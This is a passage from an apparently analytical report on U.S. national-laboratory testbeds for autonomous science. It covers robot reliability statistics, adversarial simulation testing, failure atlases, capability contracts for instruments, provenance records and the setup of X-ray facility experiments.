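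The trial suggests that a robot can handle objects that are not in exactly the same place every time, which would be useful in a laboratory. But a 96 percent success rate is too low for long unattended runs. In the color-matching experiment, the arm moved the plate 256 times. At that pace, a robot with a 4 percent chance of failing on each move would fail about every 48 minutes, and would have about a 1 in 35,000 chance of finishing the run without a failure. Mistakes can also be more serious in a laboratory, because a dropped plate may ruin 96 samples, while a robot can pick up a dropped bracket.

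Google's other success rates vary a lot by task. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) lists 93 percent for closing a toolbox, 75 percent for taking down a hanging mug and 52 percent for sweeping debris into a dustpan. Google also tested the model on pipetting, so at least one of its more than 200 tasks was laboratory work.

General language models can control robots too. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, made ten attempts at each of ten tasks with a simulated humanoid and succeeded in 61 of the 100. It fitted a part onto a cart all ten times, which is encouraging for loading lab plates, though a robot with an 80 percent success rate would still have about a one-in-nine chance of doing that. The models together succeeded in only 5 of 90 attempts at putting a dish into a dishwasher rack, which is also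 a bit like loading a lab plate.

The test is relevant to MAESTRO because the models had to learn from practice. Each model got five practice attempts per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote, which it then used in new rooms with different lighting and layouts. A laboratory robot could improve in a similar way without retraining, for example by saving a note that one supplier's plates are wider. Notes are also easier for a person to inspect and correct than changes inside a neural network. Artificial Analysis ran everything in simulation, so the test doesn't show whether this works with real plates and liquids.

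Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly but can complete real tasks when they supervise an existing controller. That favors MAESTRO's combination of agents and reusable skills, in which an agent would decide to load a plate and a trained skill would move the arm. This combination would also help with speed, since *Robot-Use Agents* notes that language models are slow to issue each command.

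Results on physical robots are lower but rising fast. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2 percent across 16 tasks on a real two-armed robot, up from 19.6 percent for its predecessor two months earlier. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) found no measurable progress on precision tasks in the year to August 2026, then a 21-fold increase in the best system's odds of success over the next three months.

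If progress continues at close to this rate, the general models available in MAESTRO's third year will be far better than those it starts with. Argonne may then have to replace skills it trained early on. Accurately labeled recordings of laboratory failures should stay useful longer, because the team can use them to train and test later models.

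## DART at Brookhaven: testing when a robot can be trusted

DART's purpose is to find out when scientists can rely on a laboratory robot. The Department of Energy listed four things that Brookhaven will develop:

- adversarial digital counterparts, or simulations that search for conditions in which a robot fails;
- a "verified failure atlas", which is presumably a catalog of failures that the team has confirmed;
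- multimodal robot learning, which combines several kinds of input, such as camera images, force and written instructions;
- methods for transferring knowledge of a task between different types of robot.

The department named no investigators, partners or numerical targets, and Brookhaven does not appear to have published its own account of DART. The lab's web page *Artificial Intelligence* describes research on embodied AI and on measuring the inaccuracies of digital twins. DART will need both, but the page does not mention the project.

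### A completed motion and a valid experiment

The department expects DART to check whether the physical and scientific results of a robot's work meet the needs of the experiment, as well as whether the robot completed its motion. A robot can complete its motion and still produce a wrong measurement. Suppose the arm on the battery bench picks up vial 32, sets it upright in the conductivity meter and lets go. Every joint reached its target, and a camera shows a vial in the right place. But the dispensing needle still held some of mixture 31 when it filled the vial, and that residue makes up 1 percent of the liquid. If mixture 31 has a conductivity of 10 and mixture 32 has a conductivity of 2, the meter will show about 2.08, which is 4 percent too high.

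Repeating the experiment may not reveal the mistake. If the robot runs the mixtures in the same order, the needle carries over the same liquid and the meter shows 2.08 again, so the wrong result looks reproducible. A chemist could catch the mistake by shuffling the order of the mixtures, or by measuring a vial of pure solvent after a highly conductive sample. These checks take time that the robot could spend on new mixtures.

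Extra sensors would catch some failures but not this contamination. A scale would detect a half-filled vial, but the contaminated vial weighs about what it should. The dispute over Berkeley's A-Lab was also about what its robots had made, rather than how well they moved.

### Searching for failures in simulation

In an adversarial test, the team searches for conditions that make the robot fail, whereas an ordinary test repeats a task under normal conditions and counts the failures. The team picks properties that could vary, such as lighting, friction, position and mass, and runs thousands of simulated attempts with different combinations. It then maps the conditions under which the robot starts to fail.

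*ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) describes a two-stage search of this kind for picking up and placing objects. Kim, who works at the Seoul company AgentAI, first spread 20,000 attempts evenly over the possible conditions, using two types of robot arm. One of them, a Franka Panda with a two-fingered gripper, then made another 10,000 attempts in the regions where it had succeeded 30 to 70 percent of the time. These attempts are the most useful for locating the boundary, because an arm that almost always succeeds is probably far from it. All 30,000 simulated attempts took less than 14 hours on one workstation. A real arm making one attempt a minute would need three weeks and could break a lot of glassware.

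Kim fitted a formula for the boundary between success and failure. For an object of mass *m* kilograms, the arm has an even chance of succeeding when the friction coefficient is

μ\*(*m*) = (1.469 + 0.419*m*) / (3.691 − 1.400*m*).

This comes to 0.43 for a 0.1-kilogram object, 0.56 for 0.5 kilograms and 0.82 for 1 kilogram. (Kim gives 0.62 for the last, which appears to be an arithmetic error.) A laboratory could use such a formula to decide which bottles need rubber pads on the gripper. But a 50 percent chance of success is far too low for laboratory work, and Kim's fit predicts at most about 95 percent in the tested range. DART will have to map the conditions under which failures are rare, which takes many more attempts because so few of them fail.

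An atlas also needs to record how the robot failed. In Kim's simulations, most failures with slippery objects happened because the arm ran out of time, probably because the objects kept sliding out of the gripper. With high friction, the most common failure was a collision with something else on the table. A better gripper might prevent the timeouts but not the collisions.

### Confirming failures on real hardware

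A simulated failure may not happen in reality. Simulators simplify contact between objects, so a vial might slip out of a simulated gripper when the real one would hold it. If the team retrains the robot to avoid that failure, it wastes effort and may make the arm slower. Simulations also miss real failures. Dried salt on the rim of a vial could stop the cap from coming off, but the simulation won't include the salt unless someone thought to add it.

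Kim tested only in simulation but planned 500 attempts with a real Franka arm, under both safe and dangerous conditions. The safe conditions matter because failures missing from the simulation would show up there.

The number of real attempts needed to test a prediction depends on the predicted failure rate. If the simulation predicts failure half the time, ten clean attempts on the real robot nearly rule that out, since a correct prediction would give that result only about 1 time in 1,000. If it predicts failure 5 percent of the time, the team needs about 60 clean attempts to reject the prediction with 95 percent confidence. An atlas with 200 such entries could need 12,000 attempts, or 500 hours of robot time at two and a half minutes each, so Brookhaven will probably have to choose which failures to verify.

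Testing in simulation could save time if the results generally match real ones. Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *REALM* with a real arm and a simulated copy of its surroundings. They adjusted 14 friction and inertia settings until the simulated arm followed recorded movements roughly as the real one had. They then ran nearly 800 pairs of real and simulated attempts with three vision-language-action models. Average task progress in simulation correlated strongly with average progress on the real arm, both overall and under each of five changes in conditions, such as a different object position.

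This correlation is encouraging for DART, but it concerns averages. It shows that simulation can identify which conditions are harder, without showing that any particular simulated failure would occur in reality. The comparison with reality also covered only five of the full benchmark's 15 kinds of change, and none of those five was purely a change in the wording of the instruction.

### What the tests found about learned robots

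REALM covers seven skills, including picking, stacking and opening drawers. Sedlacek and colleagues tested π0 and π0-FAST, both from Physical Intelligence, and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5. All three had received extra training on DROID, a large collection of recordings from the same type of robot. Each model made about 4,000 simulated attempts at ten tasks.

An unfamiliar object affected performance most, followed by a change in the object's position or orientation, and then clutter. Blur and contrast had the least effect, perhaps because the training recordings already included varied images. Moving the camera sometimes improved the scores, which is a bit worrying because a reliable robot's performance should not depend much on the camera's position. Sedlacek and colleagues concluded that the models were not ready for autonomous use in the real world.

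The main score gives partial credit. Putting an object into a container has five equally weighted stages: reaching the object, grasping it, lifting it, bringing it close to the container and getting it inside. A robot that drops a vial beside the rack can score 0.8. Partial credit helps a researcher see where a robot fails, but a chemist deciding whether to use the robot needs its success rate.

In Kim's tests, seven learned models each tried 68 simulated scenarios and failed at all of them, while a scripted controller succeeded in all 68. Only ten of the scenarios were labeled adversarial, with conditions such as dim light or a slippery surface. Another 20 were ordinary, 15 were edge cases such as transparent objects, and 23 had random variations. One of the models, a version of GR00T N1.6 further trained for the popular simulated benchmark LIBERO, had scored 97.65 percent on it.

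Kim attributes this gap to differences between the two simulators, including in their images, physics and objects. But complete failure in the ordinary scenarios suggests that the models may have been badly matched to the test. Six of the seven had no extra training for it, and the seventh had trained for a different simulator. Kim rules out a fault in the connecting software because the scripted controller worked. But that controller may not have needed the camera images or the software that turns a model's output into arm movements, so a problem in either could have gone unnoticed.

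The scripted controller's perfect score is also less impressive than it looks. In the first stage of Kim's wider search, a scripted controller on the same type of arm succeeded only 33 percent of the time, so the 68 scenarios must have been much easier. The experiment provides good evidence that a high score in one simulator may not carry over to another, but little evidence about how learned models perform after a laboratory has adapted them to its own equipment. Newer models are also better than the ones tested.

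Kim's overall "confidence score" can mislead. The retrained GR00T model scored 49 out of 100 without picking up a single object, because it moved quickly and hit nothing. But Kim separately requires a success rate of at least 92 percent before a robot passes.

### How many clean runs it takes

Long workflows need very reliable steps. If each of *k* steps succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole workflow succeeds with probability *p*ᵏ. A workflow with 100 steps that each succeed 99 percent of the time will finish about 37 percent of the time. For it to finish 90 percent of the time, each step has to succeed about 99.9 percent of the time.

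Demonstrating such reliability takes many trials. If the true failure rate is *q*, the chance of *n* clean trials is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for *q* gives roughly 3/*n*, which is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. So 300 clean trials support a claim that the robot fails less than 1 percent of the time, and 3,000 support a claim of less than 0.1 percent. One failure in 300 trials raises the bound from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent.

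The team could also test the complete workflow. Thirty runs without a failure would support a failure rate below 10 percent per run, but at 100 steps per run, the test would still require 3,000 steps.

Retries help if the robot detects its mistakes. With one independent retry, a step that succeeds 99 percent of the time fails once in 10,000, and the 100-step workflow finishes 99 percent of the time. But the robot won't retry a step if the vial is contaminated and appears to be fine.

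All these calculations assume that failures are independent, but on a real bench they often share a cause, such as a worn gripper or a batch of wide vials. Suppose a robot works perfectly on 98 percent of days but fails half its attempts on the other 2 percent, for an average failure rate of 1 percent. If the team runs 300 trials in one day, it has a 98 percent chance of seeing no failures. With independent failures at the same average rate, that chance would be only 5 percent.

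Spreading the 300 trials over 30 days would help, but the team would still have a 55 percent chance of missing the bad days. It would need about 150 days without a failure to show that fewer than 2 percent of days are bad. Clustered failures are hard to test for, but they interrupt fewer workflows. This robot would finish its 100-step workflow on about 98 percent of days, compared with 37 percent for the robot whose failures are independent.

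The mean time between human interventions has similar problems. The battery bench's figure of 12 hours came from only five interventions in 60 hours. Even if interventions happen randomly at a constant rate, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 5 to 37 hours. If nobody intervenes for *T* hours, the 95 percent lower bound on the mean time is about *T*/3.

The rate may change over time, too. New equipment often needs extra attention and old grippers wear out, so a single average can hide a robot that is getting worse. The team also has to count repairs people make remotely, or the robot will look more independent than it is.

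### Eight hours without an error

Brookhaven has already tested a sample-handling robot for the National Synchrotron Light Source II, a user facility that supplies intense X-rays to 29 experimental stations called beamlines. The laboratory's *Do Robots Dream of Electron Beams?* explains why visiting scientists might want one. At one beamline, they often arrive with hundreds of samples, and a bracket of 10 to 30 sample tubes takes only five to ten minutes to scan. Switching from tubes to a working battery means stopping the experiment, opening a protective enclosure and changing the samples by hand.

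The robot has a small commercial arm, a two-fingered gripper and a camera. Fernando, Marcello and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic integration for end-stations at scientific user facilities*, describe how it works:

1. Bluesky, open-source software for running experiments, requests a sample. All six of the department's X-ray and neutron sources use some part of Bluesky.
2. The camera finds a printed marker on the sample holder, similar to a QR code, and software calculates the holder's position and angle.
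3. The arm approaches the holder squarely and closes its fingers. If they close too far or not far enough, the software counts the grasp as a failure.
4. The arm places the holder on a mount that guides it into a precise position.
5. Bluesky takes a measurement, the arm returns the holder, and an algorithm uses the data to choose the next sample.

Brookhaven presented this work as part of an effort to build robots that learn instead of following preprogrammed steps. The robot could find samples wherever people had put them, but it followed a fixed sequence of 12 states and did not learn its movements.

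In the main test, the group put five holders on a table at different heights and angles and left the robot running overnight. It made 195 sample manipulations in eight hours, about one every two and a half minutes, without an error. Under the usual assumptions, this supports a failure rate below about 1.5 percent and a mean time between interventions of at least 2 hours and 40 minutes. The result is weaker evidence about other nights and samples, because the robot handled the same five holders throughout.

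The experiment itself was simulated. There were no X-rays, the detector produced random noise, and the algorithm chose samples by a random walk. The run therefore tested the handling and the software but not whether a sample was properly aligned with a beam or produced useful data, so a cracked sample tube would have made no difference. The software also treated a holder as correctly placed if the gripper opened, although a badly misplaced holder would probably have caused trouble when the arm returned for it.

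Fernando and colleagues also tried the system at the real beamline, where a moving platform had to carry the robot out of the X-rays' path. But the 195 manipulations took place on the table, with 3D-printed copies of the beamline's aluminum brackets.

In a separate test with a fixed camera, grasps failed mainly when the holder was more than 65 centimeters from the camera, where partly hidden markers led to inaccurate position estimates. This is something like a first entry for a failure atlas, since it identifies a condition and a likely cause. However, the robot made only four attempts at that distance and succeeded in two, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 93 percent.

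More specialized robots already do much better. According to Brookhaven National Laboratory, automated beamlines that study crystals of proteins and other large molecules routinely reach 99.96 percent reliability, and one at Brookhaven mounted almost 13,000 samples in four months. At that reliability, it would have failed about five times. To support a claim of 99.96 percent reliability, the flexible robot would need around 7,500 manipulations without a failure, which would take 38 more nights like the first.

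### Humanoid robots and transfer

Brookhaven's robotics project from the 2025 round aims for even more flexibility. The DOE Office of Science lists it as "Generalizing Scientific Acceleration with Humanoid Robots as Embodied AI", with Shinjae Yoo as principal investigator. Brookhaven does not appear to have published any results from it. A humanoid could, in principle, use doors, benches and tools built for people, but it has more ways to fail than a table-mounted arm because it has many more joints and may have to keep its balance.

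Other researchers at the lab work on related problems. Carlos Soto leads Brookhaven's work on embodied AI, according to the lab's *Embodied AI at Brookhaven Lab* (2025). The lab has also set up a Scientific Embodied Agents Lab, whose research includes robot control, simulation and world models, according to the lab's job advertisement *Postdoc*.

An intern at Brookhaven National Laboratory has connected vision-language-action models to a physical robot. In *Brookhaven Lab Intern Uses Artificial Intelligence to Train Robots*, the intern says the group has begun looking into sending a robot into the accelerator tunnel for maintenance. People can enter only when the X-ray beam is off, so a robot could reduce downtime. This would be a demanding test of trust, because a robot that got stuck in the tunnel could itself cause a shutdown.

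DART's work on transfer could allow skills to be shared between the humanoid and the simpler arm. Their joints differ, so a recording of one robot's joint angles is of little use to the other. A description of the task in terms of the object could work for both: approach the holder squarely, keep it upright, seat it on the mount and check that it is level. Each robot would then plan its own movements.

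Its reliability would not automatically carry over. Kim ran scripted controllers on four types of arm in simulation, and they succeeded 74, 62, 33 and 10 percent of the time. The comparison is rough because the arms had different grippers and faced somewhat different conditions. But the UR3e, the same model that completed Brookhaven's 195 manipulations without an error, scored lowest. Kim attributes this to the objects being about half a meter from the base, at the edge of that arm's reach.

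The kinds of failure differed too. The arm with fingers dropped objects, hit obstacles and ran out of time, while the three with suction grippers failed only by missing their grasps. But both of the arms that Kim compared in detail succeeded less than 40 percent of the time with objects heavier than about 0.94 kilograms. A failure atlas from one robot could therefore help the team choose what to test first on another, but they would still have to run the tests again.

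## TRACE at Oak Ridge: connecting robots, instruments and software across laboratories

A robot skill that passes every test at Brookhaven may still be useless to a laboratory that runs its instruments with different software. TRACE aims to give robots, instruments, AI agents, digital twins, data systems and computers a standard way to connect. According to the Department of Energy, it will build on INTERSECT, Oak Ridge's existing system for linking automated laboratories, and will develop:

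- typed capability contracts, which describe what a machine can do and what requests it accepts;
- reusable sensorimotor skills, or robot skills that combine movement with sensing;
- end-to-end provenance;
- safety tests and "mixed-fidelity" tests, which combine simulations, cheap mock-ups and real equipment;
- evaluations that other people can rerun.

TRACE aims to let another laboratory test, reproduce and use the results without rebuilding all the software. The department named no investigators, partners or numerical targets, and Oak Ridge does not appear to have published its own account of TRACE. But INTERSECT's design is public and gives a good idea of where the project will start.

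### Custom links and shared interfaces

Suppose a laboratory has 12 instruments and five control programs from different research groups. If every program needs its own link to every instrument, the laboratory needs 60 links. With a shared interface like Argonne's, each program and each instrument needs only one piece of translation software, or adapter, for a total of 17. In general, *m* programs and *n* instruments need up to *m* × *n* custom links, or about *m* + *n* adapters. Maintenance is also easier, because if a manufacturer changes one instrument's commands, the laboratory fixes one adapter instead of five links.

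A small laboratory gains much less from a shared interface. With one program and 12 instruments, it needs either 12 custom links or 13 adapters, so the shared interface takes slightly more work until the laboratory adds a second program.

A shared interface can also hide differences that matter to the experiment. In an example from *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), one machine may shake a sample when told to mix it, while another may stir it or repeatedly draw up and release the liquid. If stirring breaks up fragile crystals, two laboratories could follow the same protocol and get different results. The paper recommends that protocols state when one method can replace another. An interface can also offer optional commands, such as stirring at a set speed, but a program that relies on them will work with fewer machines.

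Some laboratories will have no machine for some steps of a protocol. *LabCompiler* (2026) describes software that checks a written protocol for defects, repairs them, and turns the protocol into steps that don't name specific devices. It then generates code for the steps the laboratory's equipment can perform and leaves the rest to people.

### A contract for a furnace

The department did not explain what it means by a typed capability contract, but INTERSECT already uses something similar. Brim, Drane and colleagues describe contracts in *A Microservices Architecture Toolkit for Interconnected Science Ecosystems* that list the requests a piece of software accepts, the purpose of each request, and the types and permitted values of the data. A value's type is the kind of thing it represents, such as a temperature in degrees Celsius rather than a bare number.

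As an illustration, a contract for a laboratory furnace might contain the following:

| Part of the contract | Furnace |
|---|---|
| Action | Heat one crucible in air |
| Inputs | Sample ID, target temperature (°C), heating rate (°C per minute), holding time (minutes) |
| Allowed range | 50 to 1,100 °C, 1 to 10 °C per minute, 0 to 2,880 minutes |
| Preconditions | Crucible inside, door closed, no other job running |
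| Result | Temperature readings every ten seconds |
| Possible errors | Door opened, temperature sensor failed, target not reached |

An AI agent that works in kelvin might request 1,073 to heat a powder to 800 °C. A furnace that accepted numbers without units would heat the powder to 1,073 °C, which is within the allowed range but 273 degrees too hot. If every temperature must carry a unit, the software can convert 1,073 K correctly or reject it. It would also reject a request for 1,200 °C, which is above the allowed range, or for 800 °C while the door was open. The software would return the reason for any rejection before anything moved or heated up, so the agent could correct its request.

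The furnace still needs its own safety switch, because someone could open the door a second after the check. *PUDA* (2026) describes control software for self-driving laboratories. An AI agent can choose a named command and its settings, but it cannot rewrite the code that operates the hardware during an experiment. That code, physical interlocks or human reviewers handle device-specific limits.

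A contract won't catch a mislabeled sample. If a crucible labeled 31 holds sample 32, the request is valid, the furnace heats correctly, and the software files an otherwise correct record under the wrong sample. Contracts mostly help with verification, which means checking whether a workflow ran correctly. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from validation, which means checking whether the workflow's result corresponds to physical reality.

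The laboratory could make this mistake detectable by preparing the two samples with different masses, such as 2.0 and 2.2 grams, and weighing each crucible before heating it. The contract could then include the right mass as a precondition. But someone has to think of each check like this, and the laboratory needs a sensor for it.

### How INTERSECT works

INTERSECT, short for Interconnected Science Ecosystem, began in October 2021 as an internal research program at Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL). One of its goals, according to ORNL's *Creating the lab of the future*, is to complete experiments in minutes instead of the days or years they typically take.

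The software divides a laboratory's work into small services, each with one or more contracts. One service might operate a microscope while another stores data. INTERSECT groups services into systems, and systems into facilities and organizations, so a program can address a specific microscope at a specific center. Each system's owners continue to run it.

Services interact in three ways. In the furnace example, they would work like this:

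- A **command** tells the furnace to heat sample 31. The service immediately acknowledges it, which means only that it accepted the command. The heating could still fail hours later.
- A **request** asks for the current temperature, and the program waits for a reply.
- An **event** announces that the furnace has reached 800 °C to any program that is listening.

All these messages pass through RabbitMQ, a program that receives and forwards them, so the planning software doesn't need a direct connection to the furnace. INTERSECT's Python toolkit checks the data types and generates a machine-readable description of each contract from the code. In an early version, every project had its own set of message definitions. Scientists asked to write ordinary functions instead, so the developers restructured the toolkit to let them.

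Brim and colleagues demonstrated the system on a local workstation, with software for three Oak Ridge user facilities: a supercomputing center, a nanoscience center and a neutron source. The software registered each facility's equipment, which produced a searchable map of computers, instruments and services. The researchers did not use any microscope or neutron instrument in the demonstration, and they did not measure speed or reliability.

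A simpler test used real equipment. *Enabling Autonomous Electron Microscopy for Networked Computation and Steering* (2022) describes how a computer elsewhere at Oak Ridge checked whether an electron microscope was scanning and moved its beam to a new position. This showed that remote control worked, which an autonomous experiment requires, along with much more.

Researchers have since released version 1.0 of the design's specification and applied it more widely, to self-driving laboratories at Oak Ridge, according to ORNL's *The INTERSECT Federated Architecture for the Scientific Laboratory of the Future*. ORNL says more than a dozen such laboratories now operate there, but it describes them as having AI make "at least one decision", so some may be fairly simple.

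ORNL's *Michela Taufer PhD*, a talk announcement, describes services that run both at Oak Ridge and at CHESS, an X-ray source at Cornell University. The National Science Data Fabric, a data-sharing project, developed them with INTERSECT. They process messages, display live data and store results, so they don't show whether a robot skill can move between the two sites.

### The 2025 testbed and roadmap

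TRACE is closely related to Oak Ridge's testbed for AI agents from the 2025 round, "A Testbed for Multi-Agent Autonomous Science: From Lab Bench to Supercomputer". The DOE Office of Science lists Rafael Ferreira da Silva as the earlier project's principal investigator. The department has not explained how the two projects will divide the work, and they could easily overlap, since TRACE is also meant to connect AI agents to instruments and computers.

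The 2025 project produced *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, a roadmap published in July 2026. It updates *A Grassroots Network and Community Roadmap for Interconnected Autonomous Science Laboratories* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani et al., 2025), which called existing autonomous laboratories "isolated islands" and proposed a network to connect them. Researchers from Oak Ridge, Argonne and SLAC, which now lead three of the four testbeds, helped write the earlier plan.

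The 2025 roadmap set 14 milestones, some with numerical targets. One was for AI agents to coordinate experiments three times faster than people could. Another was for a system to share findings among at least three facilities and reduce the number of experiments they need by more than 30 percent.

A year later, the group rated none of the 14 as achieved and six as partly achieved, including common instrument interfaces and workflows that span institutions. It left seven open and reframed one. Progress was fastest where better AI models could help and slowest where institutions had to coordinate, which is the problem TRACE mostly addresses.

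Some of that coordination concerns permissions and liability. An AI agent working for a chemist in Tennessee may need to use a furnace in Illinois, but the laboratory in Illinois won't want to give it broad access that lasts for months. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues describe this as the most-cited obstacle to using agents across facilities, and suggest permissions that expire after a single use. The laboratories also have to agree on who pays for repairs if the agent damages the furnace.

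### Simulation, cardboard and the real laboratory

In mixed-fidelity testing, a team tries an experiment in increasingly realistic settings. The team starts in simulation, then moves to a cheap mock-up, which adds real motion and contact. The last stage is the working laboratory, where results are most accurate but mistakes have the most serious consequences.

RABIT, a safety tool from the University of British Columbia, is an early example. *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs*, by Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues, describes its development in 2024 for a chemistry laboratory where programming mistakes had caused damage. For instance, a dosing machine's glass door had broken because a programmer forgot the command to open it. The group drew the tool's rules from three months of recorded commands, existing programs and the laboratory's researchers. Eleven rules are general,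 such as never moving an arm into a device with a closed door, and four are specific to that laboratory.

RABIT works in four steps:

1. It reads the state of every device.
2. It intercepts the next command and stops the experiment if a precondition is not met.
3. If the command moves an arm and a simulator is available, it checks the path for collisions.
4. It lets the command run, reads the devices again, and stops if their state differs from what it expected.

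Stopping can be dangerous in its own right, for example if it leaves an arm holding a volatile chemical.

The mock-up had two inexpensive robot arms and copies of the laboratory's equipment made from cardboard and toys. A collaborator posed as an inexperienced programmer and made 16 potentially unsafe changes to the experiment programs. RABIT initially caught 8. After the group modified it, it caught 12, and adding the simulator brought the total to 13, or 81 percent. The group made these improvements after seeing which bugs RABIT had missed, so the initial 50 percent is probably a better guide to how it would handle new bugs. It raised no false alarms in any of the tests.

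Even before the simulator was added, the modified version caught all six changes that could have broken expensive equipment, but only one of the three that would have wasted chemicals. In one of the missed cases, the arm never picked up a vial and the experiment carried on without it. RABIT could not detect this because the gripper had no pressure sensor and there was no camera.

The two arms came from different manufacturers, and when the group tried to convert their positions into a shared coordinate system, the average error was 3 centimeters. The group instead let only one arm move at a time or separated the arms with a virtual wall. TRACE could have the same problem, because two robots that accept identical commands may still register the same vial in different places.

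RABIT also took a lot of setting up. A researcher in the chemistry laboratory spent about three hours entering information about the equipment and another four debugging it. One of the mistakes was a minus sign in a location. Since RABIT accepted only one command per action, the researcher also had to choose between two ways of dispensing liquid and leave the other out of the shared interface.

Later systems still check commands before they run. The control server in *La Agente Óptima* (2026) won't start a second campaign while one is active, or any chemistry until a technician completes the setup. It also rejects a robot with no vials. The technician has to confirm the setup at the robot's computer, so a remote AI agent cannot do it. A person therefore does a check for which RABIT lacked a sensor, but a check at the start won't reveal a vial that the robot drops later.

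The digital twin in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* also stores records from earlier runs, which it uses to improve later predictions and trace the causes of subtle physical errors. For example, if a pipette had been delivering slightly too little liquid all week, such a twin could account for the shortfall in its next simulation.

Oak Ridge has also used a version of this approach. The developers of its microscope controls wrote the code on a virtual copy of the computer network, without access to the microscope, before running it on the real system. The virtual copy let them test communication, whereas TRACE also has to test what robots do to physical objects.

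### What another laboratory needs to rerun an experiment

Suppose Oak Ridge sets a furnace to 800 °C, but its sensor reads 12 degrees low, so the powder inside reaches 812 °C and becomes a useful material. A second laboratory with an accurate sensor repeats the experiment at 800 °C and gets a different result. Both temperature logs show 800 °C, so neither laboratory can tell from them why the results differ.

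Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, therefore separate the commanded, realized and observed conditions of an experiment. They also want the record to connect a result to the history of the sample and the calibration of the instruments. For the furnace run, the record would need the usual batches, amounts, software versions and human interventions, along with:

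- every container the sample passed through;
- the requested temperature program and the full sensor log;
- the date and result of the last calibration, which would reveal the 12-degree error if someone had checked recently enough;
- the versions of the protocol, contract and adapter;
- every failed attempt;
- the raw measurements and the code that analyzed them.

If an AI agent planned the experiment, the record must also include the model's version and settings, the prompt, the documents the agent retrieved, and any human approvals. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues recommend making the whole run reproducible, not just the result.

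But even a complete record may not let another laboratory reproduce the agent's decisions, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt and the company that provides it may withdraw it. The second laboratory could still test the chemistry by repeating the recorded experiments in order. To test the planning, it would have to run an agent several times from the same starting point and compare the outcomes. The TRACE team will have to specify whether its rerunnable evaluations repeat the experiments or the planning.

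According to ORNL's *ACL*, its Automated Chemistry Lab captures provenance throughout an experiment using three existing vocabularies: PROV for how something came about, DCAT for cataloging datasets, and SSN for sensors and their observations. Common vocabularies allow another laboratory's software to interpret the records without having to support a private format, but they can't make up for a calibration that nobody performed.

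### Whether it is too early for standards

One could object that laboratories vary too much, and change too quickly, for a standard to be useful yet. A change to the 2025 roadmap gives this some support. One milestone originally called for agents to communicate through gRPC and AMQP, two established messaging technologies. Within a year, the group reframed it around two newer protocols: the Model Context Protocol, which connects an AI agent to tools and data, and Agent2Agent, which connects agents to one another. A laboratory that had spent that year building to the original milestone might now have to add another layer.

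The SiLA 2 standard already offers a common way to control laboratory devices, but most instruments still ship without a standard control interface, according to Ferreira da Silva and colleagues. The incentives are weak because a laboratory with one control program saves nothing by adopting a standard, and manufacturers have little reason to support one that few customers use.

Software is only part of the problem, because two furnaces could have identical contracts but take crucibles of different sizes. *Development of Standards to Support a Modular and Autonomous Laboratory Ecosystem* describes a project at the National Institute of Standards and Technology that also covers sample holders, data and algorithms. Solid samples can be thin films, powders or larger pieces, and each needs different handling.

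The best reply is to standardize the parts that change slowly. In ten years a furnace will still need a temperature, a heating rate and a closed door, whatever protocol carries the request. If Oak Ridge keeps the contract separate from the messaging software, it can replace the messaging without rewriting every experiment. The 2025 roadmap similarly favored flexible data formats over strict standardization. Waiting would also let each laboratory keep writing its own links, which become harder to replace as more experiments depend on them.

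This reply is fairly convincing for simple instruments such as furnaces. It is weaker for robot skills, because nobody yet knows which details of a gripper or camera a contract must include for a skill to work at another laboratory. Oak Ridge would do better to try a skill at two or three laboratories before settling on a contract format for robot skills.

TRACE could begin by connecting to the other testbeds. Argonne already has MADSci and Brookhaven uses Bluesky, so neither is likely to switch to INTERSECT. Adapters linking INTERSECT to MADSci and Bluesky would let Oak Ridge send an experiment to either laboratory. The hours needed to get the first experiment running would be a good early measure of whether TRACE saves any work.

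## SPIRE at SLAC: automating X-ray and electron experiments

A robot on a practice bench can drop a vial without costing anyone much. SPIRE has to work at facilities where visiting scientists get a few days of X-rays and may wait months for more. The Department of Energy said it will combine:

- physical handling of samples;
- intelligent detectors, which presumably process some of the data themselves;
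- control of the accelerator and the instruments;
- persistent experiment state, or a lasting record of where the experiment stands;
- computing that ranges from small processors near the detector to supercomputers.

The record of the experiment's state would matter most when something goes wrong. If the control software crashes, the record should show which sample is in the beam, how the accelerator was set and which measurements remain, so that the experiment can resume where it stopped.

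Unlike the other three laboratories, SLAC published its own account of its project on October 8. *SLAC leads new project to build the self-driving laboratory of the future*, which AZoM (2026) reprinted under another headline, names Angelo Dragone, a deputy head of SLAC's Technology Innovation Directorate, as the lead investigator. Auralee Edelen, who runs the machine learning department in the Accelerator Directorate, is a co-leader. The partners are Stanford University, the University of Chicago, and the Argonne, Brookhaven and Lawrence Berkeley laboratories, with advisers from industry. Each of the three partner laboratories runs an X-ray facility, so SPIRE can test whether its methods work at other facilities.

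SLAC wants an AI agent to interpret data during an experiment and adjust the samples and the beam, partly by directing robot arms. It expects the testbed to affect every part of its large X-ray and electron facilities. That is ambitious for about $2.5 million a year, SPIRE's share if the department splits the money evenly.

### How an X-ray laser experiment runs

SLAC's best-known facility is the Linac Coherent Light Source (LCLS), an X-ray laser that visiting teams can use to study, for example, how a protein changes shape when light hits it.

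1. An accelerator brings bunches of electrons to nearly the speed of light. The electrons then pass through undulators, long rows of magnets that make them wiggle and give off X-rays. A pulse often lasts 30 to 50 femtoseconds, or millionths of a billionth of a second, which is short enough to catch atoms in the middle of a movement.
2. A thin jet of liquid carries tiny protein crystals across the beam. Other experiments put droplets on a moving tape or mount solid samples on a frame. The X-rays usually destroy a crystal they hit, so the next pulse needs a new one.
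3. An ordinary laser flashes just before each X-ray pulse and starts the change in shape. By varying the delay between the two, the team collects the frames of a film.
4. A detector records the pattern of spots that the scattered X-rays make.
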